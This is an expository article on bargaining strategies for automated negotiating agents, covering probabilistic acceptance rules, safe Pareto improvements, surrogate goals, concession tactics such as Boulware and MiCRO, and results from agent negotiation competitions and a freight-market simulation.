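*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the general formula for an equal split. If a proposer offers the responder a share *x* of less than half, the responder must accept with a probability below 1 / (2(1 − *x*)).

In the bicycle sale, the buyer's agent thinks the seller should gain $30. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 40, so the agent accepts any price above $70 with a probability just under 30 / (*p* − 40).

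| Price | Probability must stay below | Buyer's average gain at that limit | Average surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | No limit | $30 | $0 |
| $76 | 0.83 | $20 | $10 |
| $82 | 0.71 | $12.86 | $17.14 |
| $90 | 0.60 | $6 | $24 |

Suppose the agent accepts $82 with probability 0.70. The seller's expected gain is 0.70 × 42 = $29.40 and the buyer's is 0.70 × 18 = $12.60, for a total of $42 out of a possible $60. A seller who would have been content with $70 loses 60 cents on average by pretending that only $82 is fair. A sincere seller who won't go below $82 still has a 70% chance of a sale.

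This rule does better than either simple policy in the model where a share *q* of the sellers who ask for $82 are sincere. Always holding at $70 earned the buyer an average of 30 × (1 − *q*) dollars, and always paying $82 earned $18. With this rule, if the insincere sellers know it and drop to $70, the buyer averages 12.6*q* + 30 × (1 − *q*) dollars. That beats always holding whenever any sellers are sincere, and beats always paying unless *q* is above about 69%. Above that level, always paying would earn more only until other sellers noticed and began to ask for $82 too.

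The rule also removes the race to commit in the asymmetric concert game, provided that both sides regard a coin toss between the concerts as fair. A flexible agent that meets a fixed one would then go along with the fixed agent's concert just under three-quarters of the time. Neither principal would gain by sending a fixed agent, because one that insists on Bach would average just under 3, compared with 3 for a flexible agent from the coin toss, and one that insists on Stravinsky would average just under 1.5, compared with 1.5.

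Honest disagreement still has a cost. If the seller insists on $82, the pair loses $18 on average. They can do better if the seller's agent follows the rule too. It thinks that the buyer should gain $18, so it can go below $82 as long as the buyer averages slightly less than that. At $77.50, a sale with a probability just under 0.8 satisfies both agents, because the seller averages just under $30 and the buyer just under $18. The pair now loses about $12, which is the gap between their two fair prices. An honest disagreement over one dollar would cost them about one dollar. (They have to use a single random draw. If each agent separately accepted 80% of the time, only 64% of the sales would go through.)

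People in ultimatum experiments also refuse low offers more often than high ones, but they are harsher than the rule requires. The acceptance rates below come from one study that *ultimatum game* cites.

| Offer out of $10 | Rule's limit | People who accepted | Proposer's average gain from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | No limit | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
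| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

A proposer does best against these responders by offering half, or $5, though offering $4 does almost as well. Responders who scored high on a test of careful reasoning seem to have accepted $4 about 92% of the time and $5 about 99% of the time, so offering them $4 earned the proposer more on average ($5.52 compared with $4.95).

Yudkowsky's suggestion belongs to *logical decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as though others may already have predicted its choice. According to the article, nobody has formally derived the rule from such a theory. The incentive calculation doesn't depend on the theory, but it does assume that the counterpart can foresee the refusals.

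### When an acceptable outcome is certain to exist

When several players each have their own list of acceptable deals, it isn't obvious that any deal will be on every list. *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal into a theorem that settles this question for a wide class of games.

Each player has a finite set of actions, and a strategy assigns a probability to each action. An outcome consists of one strategy per player. Every player has a continuous utility function and a *fair set*, which contains the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. A player may consider it fair to exploit others. The bargaining procedure chooses an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set.

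A player's fair set must come from a response rule, which takes an outcome and returns a set of strategies for that player. The outcome belongs to the fair set if the player's own strategy is among those returned. The returned set must never be empty, and it must be convex, so that if it contains two strategies it also contains every mixture of them. The rule must also have a closed graph, which roughly means that a series of acceptable responses can't converge on an unacceptable one. These conditions imply that whatever the others do, each player has some response that keeps it from being exploited; in haggling, for example, a party can always refuse to trade.

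The proof combines all the response rules into one and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem guarantees at least one outcome in which every player's strategy is among those its own rule returns, so this outcome is in every fair set. The mutually fair outcomes form a compact set, so any continuous function reaches a maximum on it. One can therefore pick the best outcomes for the first player, then the best of those for the second player, and so on. No other mutually fair outcome is better than the result for one player without being worse for another.

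In one example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would get 1 each from full cooperation, but each thinks that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also lowers the payoff it allows the other by 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. If both end up with *u*, then *u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*), which gives about 0.77. Without this deduction, they would get 0.8 each, as in Armstrong's version. Their disagreement lowers each player's payoff by 0.2, and the deduction, which gives each an incentive to be generous, lowers it by only about 0.03 more.

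The theorem guarantees that a mutually fair outcome exists, but that outcome may be poor. In the bicycle example, it adds little because both parties already find "no sale" acceptable. The theorem also takes the fair sets as given and doesn't prove that a player would lose by announcing a false one. It doesn't protect a player with low standards either. In another example, one player considers any outcome fair if that player cooperates, and the procedure doesn't determine how much the other player must give in return.

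### Recovering some of the lost surplus

These rules discourage unfair demands by giving up some surplus. A *safe Pareto improvement* can make failed negotiations less harmful without changing how anyone bargains. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers principals who let representatives play a game for them and can't predict how the representatives will play it. New instructions to the representatives are a safe Pareto improvement if they are certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would have.

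In their example, two countries want the same desert because it has oil. Each can send an army and either demand the desert or yield it. If both demand it, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they get 1 each. They could also send only their leaders to make demands. If both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and the countries get 1 each. But a country without an army gets −5 if the other has one, so neither will disarm alone.

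Each country can tell its representative to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives then face the same choices and value the outcomes the same way, so they should demand or yield as they would have with armies. If both demand, there is no war and each country gets 1. In the original game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands a quarter of the time, so war occurs one time in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

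This argument rests on two assumptions. First, representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play any two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions very weak, but the second is a strong assumption about a representative who knows that the clash is harmless. A principal might also choose a more aggressive representative once clashes do less harm.

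The principals also have to agree on which improvement to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem with programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two AI assistants are choosing a time for their principals to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both get 0. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite because it expects the other to yield.

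A *renegotiation program* first checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original strategies. Here, they could agree to replace any clash with the third slot.

Each program can avoid a new dispute over which improvement to propose by offering a whole set of improvements and adjusting the set to the other program. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that each principal then has reason to use a program that, if everyone uses one, guarantees each principal at least what it would get from its least favourite efficient outcome. For the meeting, that is 1 each. The argument assumes that counterparts don't punish a program for offering more. This is doubtful, because a counterpart might profit from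 answering a larger offer with a narrower one of its own. One suggested repair is for a program to make the extra offers only to counterparts that don't respond this way.

The guaranteed floor is useful when failing to agree is worse for both parties than giving in, as in the war over the desert. It doesn't help in a sale where only the price is at issue, because each party's least favourite efficient price leaves that party no better off than having no deal.

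Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose a more ambitious scheme that could in principle recover all the value lost when negotiations fail. The players sell an outsider a security that pays out when their negotiation goes badly. Suppose the buyer's and seller's agents fail to agree 30% of the time. The principals could promise that, if this happens, the bicycle will still change hands. The buyer would pay $100, the seller would receive $40, and the holder of the security would collect the other $60. Neither principal gains from a sale on those terms, so the agents have as much reason to agree as before. An outsider who expects a 30% failure rate would pay up to $18 for the security. If it sold for $18 and the principals split the money, each would keep $9 whether or not the agents agreed, and their combined expected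 gain would be the full $60.

This only works if the players sell the security before they make any other commitments. Otherwise they could raise its price by committing to strategies that are likely to fail. An acceptance rule that an operator has already published is such a commitment, so it doesn't combine easily with this scheme. The scheme also needs the true reservation values. A seller with a limit of $40 who claimed it was $60 would receive $60 whenever the talks failed, and would have less reason to let them succeed.

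Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested simpler tools on 50,000 randomly generated games of each of seven sizes. Letting players make side payments greatly increased how often the method found a safe Pareto improvement and how much the improvement was worth. But side payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to choose.

A *surrogate goal* can protect a single principal from threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a competitor who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. The owner tells the business's AI agent to care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing the advertising. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses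 and the competitor carries out that threat, the business is unharmed. This works only if the competitor believes that the agent treats both threats alike.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal in 101 scenarios. Just telling a model about the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a method that used three separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The tests used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the weak results for plain instructions may be out of date.

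### False reservation values

The acceptance rule makes it unprofitable to lie about what is fair, but it doesn't stop a seller from inventing a limit, as the seller who claimed to need at least $64 did. Suppose a seller with a limit of $40 says it is $60. If the agent believes this, it considers $80 an equal split and accepts it every time, so the seller gains $40 instead of $30.

According to *ultimatum game*, Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always reach the Pareto frontier and also give others no reason to misstate their preferences. Yudkowsky responded with his rule, which gives up some surplus to keep the incentives right. But an agent can calculate the right penalty only if it knows what the counterpart gains at each price.

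The buyer's agent could ignore the claim and assume that every seller's limit is $40. Lying then gains a seller nothing, but the rule encourages a seller whose limit really is $60 to demand more. This seller gains $10 at $70. At $82 it gains $22 with a probability of about 0.71, an average of $15.70. At $100 it gains $40 half the time, an average of $20. The honest seller therefore does best by demanding $100, which leaves the buyer with nothing.

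In general, if the agent underestimates the seller's limit, the seller benefits from making higher demands. If the agent overestimates it, the seller gains nothing by demanding more than the agent's fair price, but that price is too generous. A steeper penalty would guard against underestimates but lose more deals with sellers who sincerely disagree about what is fair. To stop a seller with a limit of $60 from asking for more than $70, the agent would have to accept $82 with a probability below 10/22, or about 0.45. If it then met a sincere seller with a limit of $40 who insisted on $82, the pair would keep, on average, only about $27 of their $60 joint gain.

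Evidence of a negotiator's limit would help more than a better formula. For example, a seller who says they can't take less than $60 might be able to show a written offer of $60 from someone else. Without such evidence, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies, whatever probabilities the agent uses.

### Second attempts and sellers who don't know the rule

The numbers also depend on a refusal being final. If a seller refused at $82 can come back and sell for $70, asking for $82 first earns the seller an average of 0.70 × 42 + 0.30 × 30 = $38.40, compared with $30 for asking for $70 straight away. A seller who can ask for $82 twice under different names earns an average of $38.22. The agent should therefore make one random draw per bicycle and keep to the result whoever is asking. Yudkowsky similarly points out that a worse offer doesn't penalise a counterpart who can get the same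 offer again elsewhere.

But once the agent has refused $82, and the seller offers $70, refusing again costs the buyer $30, so the seller may well doubt that the agent will do it. Wikipedia's *Ultimatum game* explains that if the players will meet only a fixed number of times, a responder who cares only about money will accept any offer in the last round, so its earlier threats to refuse aren't credible either. If the number of rounds isn't fixed, a responder can refuse now to build a reputation. Software may have an advantage because an operator can program an agent to keep to its refusals, but sellers still have to know about the program and believe that it works.

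One way to inform the other side is to announce the rule in advance. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee at a financial-technology company describes doing this before a pay review. The employee told their boss that the probability of staying would be 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% after being put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The employee ran a risk analytics team, and a commenter warned that colleagues elsewhere might see the same approach as a nasty trick and stop trusting the person.

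The boss didn't see the die, but the employee had offered to use a hashed random seed, which would have let the boss check the result. An agent could publish a hash of its random number before the talks, which would commit it to the number without revealing it, and then reveal the number afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) likewise bases safe Pareto improvements on commitments that others can verify only after the event. An auditor could also test over many negotiations whether an agent refuses as often as it should.

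Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that a counterpart can commit first. A seller might say that it fixed its price at $82 before hearing about the agent's rule, so the agent's refusal can't change the price. The answer in *ultimatum game* is to apply the same probability anyway. If a robot accepts only $9 out of $10, a proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, at least if somebody designed the robot, because otherwise people would build such robots.

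This seems too strict for a shop assistant who has no power to change the price. People appear to make this distinction, since they accept $2 far more often when the experimenter has prevented the proposer from offering more. But an agent that made allowances for everyone with a fixed price would encourage sellers to fix their prices. The agent would need to ask who set the price and whether its refusals could influence that person. Refusing a shop assistant's price, for example, may still influence the shop's owner.

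Suppose sellers also meet buyers' agents that always pay $82, and can't tell them apart from those that accept it with probability 0.70. Asking for $82 is profitable if more than one agent in 21 always pays. If one in five always pays, the others have to lower their probability to about 0.64 to keep deterring sellers. Principals with firm agents then lose deals because other people's agents are lenient. A firm agent avoids this if sellers can distinguish it from the lenient ones.

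### Turning down a deal the principal wants

A buyer may reasonably object when an agent turns down a bicycle at $82 because of a random number, since the buyer would have gained $18 from the purchase. Accepting $82 only 70% of the time costs the buyer an average of $5.40 per offer, compared with always accepting. If no seller changes its behaviour in response, the buyer gets nothing in return.

Under this policy, the buyer gains more on average than by always paying if at least 31% of the sellers who would otherwise have asked for $82 ask for $70 instead. Each seller who does so raises the buyer's gain from $18 to $30.

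A firm that buys from the same supplier every month can expect to benefit from its own refusals. Someone who buys one bicycle mostly benefits from refusals the agent made for earlier buyers, and accepts a risk that helps later ones. This buyer would like their own copy of the agent to accept an unfair demand while every other copy refuses. But if the operator lets principals overrule a refusal, sellers will learn to wait for the principal to step in, and refusals will no longer deter unfair demands.

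An operator could spread the cost by compensating buyers who lose a deal this way. Paying $18 to each of the 30% who are refused would cost an average of $5.40 per $82 offer, which a small fee on the agent's other deals could cover. At least, the operator should tell buyers about the rule before they hire the agent, since some would rather pay $82 than risk going without a bicycle.

A strict limit of $70 would be easier to explain to buyers and sellers. It would deter pretenders at least as well, as one commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* pointed out. But the buyer would lose every deal with a seller who sincerely held out for $82, whereas the probabilistic rule would lose 30% of them. The case for leaving acceptance to chance therefore depends on how many counterparts are sincere.

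## Programmed negotiators: concession schedules and their tournament results

Accepting $82 with probability 0.70 is a rule for answering a seller's price, but the buyer's agent also needs a rule for making its own offers. Programmers have written such rules since the 1990s. Most of their agents exchange offers without supporting arguments, so a seller gains nothing by telling them that $82 is fair, even if the seller believes it.

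### Conceding by the clock

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, built negotiators out of simple functions called tactics. Each tactic bases an offer on a single consideration, such as the time left or the counterpart's behaviour. The agent takes a weighted average of these offers and can change the weights during the talks. Faratin and colleagues had in mind a process at British Telecom in which software agents for different departments would bargain over matters such as the price and deadline for vetting a customer.

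The best-known tactic depends only on time. For a buyer who opens at price *a*, has a limit of *b* and must finish by round *T*, the offer in round *t* is

offer(*t*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (*t* / *T*)^(1/β)

The parameter β determines when the buyer gives ground. Here are the offers of a buyer who moves from $50 to $100 over ten rounds:

| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $55.00 | $81.55 |
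| 3 | $50.12 | $65.00 | $89.30 |
| 5 | $51.56 | $75.00 | $93.53 |
| 7 | $58.40 | $85.00 | $96.56 |
| 9 | $79.52 | $95.00 | $98.96 |
| 10 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

Researchers call a tactic with β below 1 *Boulware*, after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers, and one with β above 1 a *conceder*. Code from TU Delft treats a β of zero as a special case, a hardliner that never concedes.

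The choice of β can change the price a lot. Suppose the seller's agent comes down from $100 to $40 in ten equal steps and makes the first offer in each round, and each agent accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. The bicycle then sells for $58 if the buyer's β is 0.2 and for $86.24 if β is 5. The principals and their limits are the same in both cases, and neither price reflects anyone's view of what is fair.

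All three buyers in the table offer $100 in the last round, so a seller who can wait should refuse everything until then. The operator could prevent this by entering the buyer's fair point of $70 as *b* instead of the reservation value. Waiting would then earn a seller at most $70, but the agent would lose deals with sellers whose true minimum is $82, as with any strict limit.

Conceding slowly can also fail to hide a buyer's limit. A seller who knows the formula, the opening offer and the deadline can estimate the Boulware buyer's limit by round five, when the buyer has conceded less than $2. By comparing the offers of $50.51 in round four and $51.56 in round five, the seller can work out that β is about 0.2 and put the limit within a dollar of $100.

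A counterpart who doesn't know the formula can still infer where the offers are heading from the size of the steps. If a buyer offers $70, $78, $82 and then $84, each increase is half the previous one, and continuing the pattern leads to $86. *The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* (Tey et al., 2021) connects decreasing concessions with a disadvantage in dividing the surplus. Shrinking steps suggest that a limit is near, which can hurt either side. If the buyer's limit really is $86, the steps reveal it and the seller can hold out for that price. If the limit is $100, the steps are a bluff, and a seller who believes it will settle for too little. A cautious agent shouldn't treat the pattern as proof of the buyer's limit.

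Some agents make such inferences automatically, using an *opponent model*, which is an estimate of the counterpart's preferences, reservation value or strategy. *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (de Jonge, 2022) describes agents that assume the counterpart's concessions depend on the time elapsed, predict how far it will concede, and refuse any offer worse than that. If the prediction is right, no other policy could do better against that counterpart. But when all the other agents adapt this way, a stubborn agent does best because they give in to it.

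### Copying the other side's concessions

A *tit-for-tat* tactic bases its concessions on the counterpart's concessions rather than on time. If the seller comes down by $5, the buyer goes up by $5. Other versions copy the percentage change, or an average over several rounds. De Jonge says that such an agent can't take much advantage of a counterpart who concedes too fast, but is also hard to exploit.

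Dollar-for-dollar copying is easy to exploit because it ends halfway between the two opening figures. If the buyer opens at $50 and the seller at $100, they meet at $75. If the seller opens at $130 instead, they meet at $90. An opening figure that pulls later offers toward itself is called an *anchor*, and here every extra $2 on the seller's anchor raises the price by $1. A seller who opens at $130 can also claim to have been generous, having come down by $40 instead of $25.

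Concessions are harder to measure when the parties are negotiating more than the price. The lock in the earlier example is worth $15 to the buyer and $5 to the seller. If the seller adds it for free, the buyer's agent counts this as a $15 concession and raises its offer by $15 to match, so the seller ends up $10 better off, even without planning to. This happens because the agent can only measure a concession by what it is worth to its own principal, which may be very different from what it cost the other side.

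Tit-for-tat's idea of fairness applies to the concessions, not the resulting deal. Two parties who concede equal amounts have treated each other evenly, even if one started from an absurd price. A seller who opens at $82 because that is the going rate, and sees no reason to move, gets no concessions from a tit-for-tat buyer.

### Zeuthen's rule

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the party with more to lose from a breakdown should concede. Computer scientists later turned his idea into a strategy for the *monotonic concession protocol*. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. They agree if either is offered at least as much as it asked for. Otherwise, each agent may repeat its proposal or make one that is better for the counterpart. If both repeat their proposals, the talks end without a deal.

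Each agent decides whether to move by comparing two numbers. A party's *risk* is

(gain from its own proposal − gain from the counterpart's proposal) / gain from its own proposal

A party's risk is the highest probability of a breakdown that it should accept to stand firm. If the buyer proposes $70 and the seller $82, the buyer would gain $30 from its own proposal and $18 from the seller's, so its risk is 12/30, or 0.40. The seller would gain $42 from its own proposal and $30 from the buyer's, so its risk is 12/42, or about 0.29. The party with the lower risk, here the seller, concedes.

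The conceding party moves just far enough to make the other party's risk the lower one. Comparing risks is equivalent to multiplying the two parties' gains under each proposal, and the party whose proposal has the smaller product must move. The buyer's proposal gives 30 × 30 = 900 and the seller's gives 18 × 42 = 756. No price has a product above 900, so the seller must drop all the way to $70. If the buyer had opened at $55, it would have had to move first, since 45 × 15 is only 675. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that the procedure leads to the Nash solution.

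Unlike a time-based concession schedule, Zeuthen's rule leads toward a particular split, the one that is fair by Nash's standard. That is convenient if both sides accept that standard. But if the seller considers the going rate fair, ignores the rule and stays at $82, the buyer's agent stays at $70 and there is no sale.

The rule also requires each agent to know what the other would gain. If the seller falsely claims to need at least $64, its apparent gains are $18 at its own price and $6 at the buyer's, which gives a risk of 0.67. The buyer then has the lower risk and must keep conceding until it reaches $82, the Nash solution for the false limit, so it hands over the $12 even though it followed the algorithm perfectly.

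### Counting offers instead of dollars

Dave de Jonge's MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) needs no estimate of the counterpart's gains. It doesn't even need exact figures for its own principal, only a ranking of the possible deals. It works as follows:

1. Before the talks, list every possible deal from best to worst for the principal.
2. On each turn, count the different offers made so far (*m*) and the different offers received (*n*).
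3. If *m* is no larger than *n*, propose the next deal on the list, unless it is worse than no deal.
4. Otherwise, repeat an earlier offer at random.
5. Accept any offer at least as good as the worst deal it would currently propose, provided that it also beats having no deal.

MiCRO ignores the size of the counterpart's concessions because, De Jonge argues, an agent that doesn't know the counterpart's preferences can't tell a large concession from a small one. MiCRO therefore counts every new offer as a concession and answers with the smallest concession it can make.

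Suppose two MiCRO agents bargain over the bicycle on a website that accepts whole-dollar prices from $40 to $100. The buyer's agent works up from $40 and the seller's down from $100, and they meet at $70. That is the middle of the permitted range, which is not necessarily an equal split between the buyer and the seller. If the website accepted prices up to $140, they would meet at $90.

Counting offers also favours a party with fewer preferences. Suppose the seller doesn't mind whether to hand over the bicycle on Monday or Tuesday, while Tuesday would cost the buyer $20 in missed plans. The seller can make two offers at each price without giving up anything, and the buyer's agent answers both with real concessions. On the website with the $100 maximum, two MiCRO agents would agree on a Monday handover at about $75 instead of $70. De Jonge proved that this kind of loss has a limit. Against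 any counterpart that behaves consistently (one that doesn't, for instance, ask for less than it has already turned down), MiCRO never agrees to a deal worse than the one at which two MiCRO agents' lists would first overlap.

That protects the principal from exploitation but not from losing the deal. A seller who asks for $82 and sticks to it gets offers of $40 and $41, then only repeats of those offers. MiCRO doesn't distinguish a stubborn counterpart from one who opened with an honest figure and has no room to concede.

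When more than two parties negotiate, it is harder to tell who has conceded enough. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) prefer a version of the MiCRO strategy that concedes only as fast as the slowest counterpart. They rejected a version that matches whichever counterpart has made the most new offers, because two such agents would keep conceding to each other while a third conceded nothing, and could end up proposing a deal that was excellent for the third and poor for themselves. The preferred version could deadlock at first, because an agent that accepted a proposal instead of making one didn't appear to have conceded. They fixed this by counting acceptances as concessions.

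### When to accept

A negotiating agent also needs an *acceptance condition*, which decides whether to take the offer on the table or make another. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) sorts the conditions in use into a few types. Under the most common one, the agent accepts an offer at least as good as its own next offer. Under others, it compares the offer with its own previous offer or a fixed threshold, or accepts anything once a certain share of the time has passed. Many agents combine these conditions. IAMhaggler, for example, scored deals from 0 to 1 and accepted any offer that scored at least 0.88, or that came within about 2% of its own previous or next offer.

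A purely time-based acceptance condition is the easiest to exploit. If an agent accepts any offer after 92% of the time has passed, its counterpart can wait and make a greedy offer at 93%. A fixed threshold prevents this, but it also loses every deal worth less than the threshold.

Baarslag and colleagues designed combined acceptance conditions that keep the usual comparison with the agent's own next offer and add a second test near the deadline. In one version, an agent with ten seconds left accepts the current offer if it is at least as good as every offer received in the previous ten seconds. The reasoning is that a better offer is unlikely to arrive in the time left. A seller who knew this could ask a buyer's agent for $99 throughout the earlier ten seconds and then drop to $98, which would pass the test.

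To compare acceptance conditions, Baarslag and colleagues removed the acceptance mechanisms from seven agents that had entered a 2010 competition. They then gave each condition in turn to three of the best agents and left the opponents unable to accept any offer. The combined conditions did better than most of the simple ones. The design isolates the effect of the acceptance condition well, but the opponents' bidding tactics were already fixed, so none of them tried to exploit the condition.

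Baarslag and colleagues studied acceptance conditions that work with any method of making offers. The probabilistic rule for accepting $82 is such a condition, so a developer could add it to a clock-based schedule. But the agent's own offers would also have to respect the rule. If the schedule climbs past $70, the seller only has to wait for the agent to offer, with certainty, a price that the rule would have accepted only some of the time.

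### What the competitions showed

Researchers have entered such agents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. The agents usually bargain over several issues at once, with private preferences and a deadline. In one small scenario, the buyer and seller of a laptop must agree on its brand, hard disk size and monitor size. Each issue has three options, so there are 27 possible deals. Each agent scores every deal between 0 and 1, and the agents with the highest average scores across their negotiations win.

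Over the years, entrants used increasingly elaborate models of their opponents. De Jonge then ran MiCRO, which doesn't model its opponent, against the top agents of 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 on sets of two-party scenarios from the earlier competitions. MiCRO came first or shared first place each time. Some margins were small. Against the 2013 agents, MiCRO averaged 0.68 and the best of those agents averaged 0.65.

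De Jonge concluded that the scenarios were too easy. In 29 of the 35 scenarios from 2012 and 2013, the deal that two MiCRO agents would reach gave both sides scores within 0.1 of the Nash solution. An agent could reach a sensible compromise just by working down its list, so an opponent model had little to add. De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential in general and doesn't recommend MiCRO for practical use or for bargaining with people. In the example of the website with the $140 maximum, the same procedure produces a lopsided deal, giving the seller $50 of the $60 surplus.

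The 2022 competition used randomly generated scenarios and let the 19 agents remember earlier encounters with each opponent. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, analyses a rerun of it with 427,500 negotiations. These four agents show the range of results:

| Agent | Own average score | Counterparts' average score | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul (1st) | 0.739 | 0.696 | 89% |
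| MiCRO (10th) | 0.640 | 0.515 | 71% |
| AgentFish (16th) | 0.590 | 0.911 | Almost 100% |
| SmartAgent (19th) | 0.551 | 0.362 | 57% |

AgentFish nearly always made a deal but let its counterparts have most of the gain, while SmartAgent failed to reach a deal in more than 40% of its negotiations. Overall, 18% of negotiations failed. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not explain these failures, because a failed negotiation scored zero for both sides and the agents knew from the start that any deal would score at least that much.

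MiCRO's tenth place is misleading. Renting also asked which agent a principal should choose if the other principals were choosing carefully too. Two MiCRO agents averaged 0.820 each when they met, and none of the other 18 agents scored more than 0.764 against MiCRO. A principal who expected to face MiCRO would therefore do best to send MiCRO as well. ChargingBoul, which had the highest average score, was not the best choice against itself. Apart from MiCRO, only SuperAgent was, and two SuperAgents averaged only 0.767.

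This makes MiCRO the least exploitable agent in the field in one useful sense, although a program written specifically to beat it might have done better. It ranked low because it failed to reach deals with some agents when a more flexible policy could have. It did worst against ProcrastinAgent, averaging 0.104 to ProcrastinAgent's 0.085. Whether firmness is worth the lost deals depends on how often a principal will meet such agents. Renting ranked the agents in every possible group of two or more of the 19, more than 524,000 groups, and every agent came first in some of them.

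Memory made a large difference to some agents. DreamTeam109Agent finished third when the agents kept their records between negotiations, but 17th when Renting erased those records after each one. It had recorded how quickly each opponent bargained and how lenient it needed to be with that opponent. Every negotiation was about something different, so the agent was learning about its opponents' policies rather than any particular deal.

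### A freight market with rivals

ANAC agents usually bargain in isolated pairs, but a real seller can often turn to another buyer. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, tested what this changes in a simulated freight market, where shippers need goods moved and carriers move them. (All of them work for Freight Technologies, a company that develops negotiation software for this industry.)

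Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, and each pair had 12 turns to agree on a price. As in the monotonic concession protocol, nobody could take back a concession. A matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier. Shippers preferred their cheapest agreed deals and carriers preferred their best-paid ones, so an agent could agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

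Nine kinds of agent played both roles:

- R followed fixed rules, with an ambitious opening and concessions that halved each time. RV added an estimate of whether to close now or continue, and conceded faster when its other talks were going badly.
- IS sampled possible limits for the counterpart and searched for the best reply.
- OPT and OPT2 calculated the offer with the highest expected value. OPT2 also fitted a straight line to the counterpart's past offers to predict the next one.
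- ML and ML2 learned to imitate OPT2's offers. ML2 also learned when to accept.
- RL and RL2 learned by trial and error. RL practised against one opponent at a time, while RL2 also had to beat one or two rivals for the job.

OPT and OPT2 varied their offers slightly at random so that a counterpart couldn't easily work out the formula. This was sensible, since a counterpart can learn a lot from two of a Boulware buyer's offers.

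The balanced market had all nine agents on both sides and ran for 400 negotiations. One of the other two markets had only seven carriers, and the other had only seven shippers. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues left out each of the 36 possible pairs of agents in turn and ran 12 negotiations for each. The table gives each carrier's match rate, followed by its average margin over the route's reference price. A carrier without a match counts as zero.

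| Carrier agent | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 79%, $98.50 | 84%, $111.90 | 62%, $65.10 |
| RL | 62%, $90.40 | 84%, $142.00 | 16%, $40.80 |
| OPT2 | 80%, $83.50 | 91%, $113.80 | 69%, $64.40 |
| OPT | 79%, $79.80 | 87%, $78.70 | 76%, $75.40 |
| IS | 69%, $71.40 | 82%, $115.20 | 23%, $30.60 |
| ML | 89%, $46.40 | 94%, $61.40 | 86%, $59.90 |
| RL2 | 92%, $28.70 | 93%, $35.50 | 92%, $36.40 |
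| RV | 92%, −$21.80 | 93%, $0.20 | 89%, −$40.40 |
| R | 93%, −$45.80 | 93%, −$18.50 | 94%, −$62.10 |

RL had learned to hold out for a good price. When carriers were scarce, it beat all eight rivals. When shippers were scarce, they could hire a cheaper carrier, and RL's match rate fell to 16%, from 62% in the balanced market. In training, RL had never agreed on a price and then lost the job to a competitor. IS, which also had no representation of competitors, collapsed in the same way.

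RL's overall average was still fifth of the nine despite the fall in its match rate. When it did get a job in that market, it earned about $250 over the reference price, compared with about $105 for ML2. R found work in 94% of the negotiations but lost $62 on average, partly because it had, in effect, the wrong reservation value. The rules let carriers accept prices up to 7.5% below the reference price, even though any price below it scored worse than having no job.

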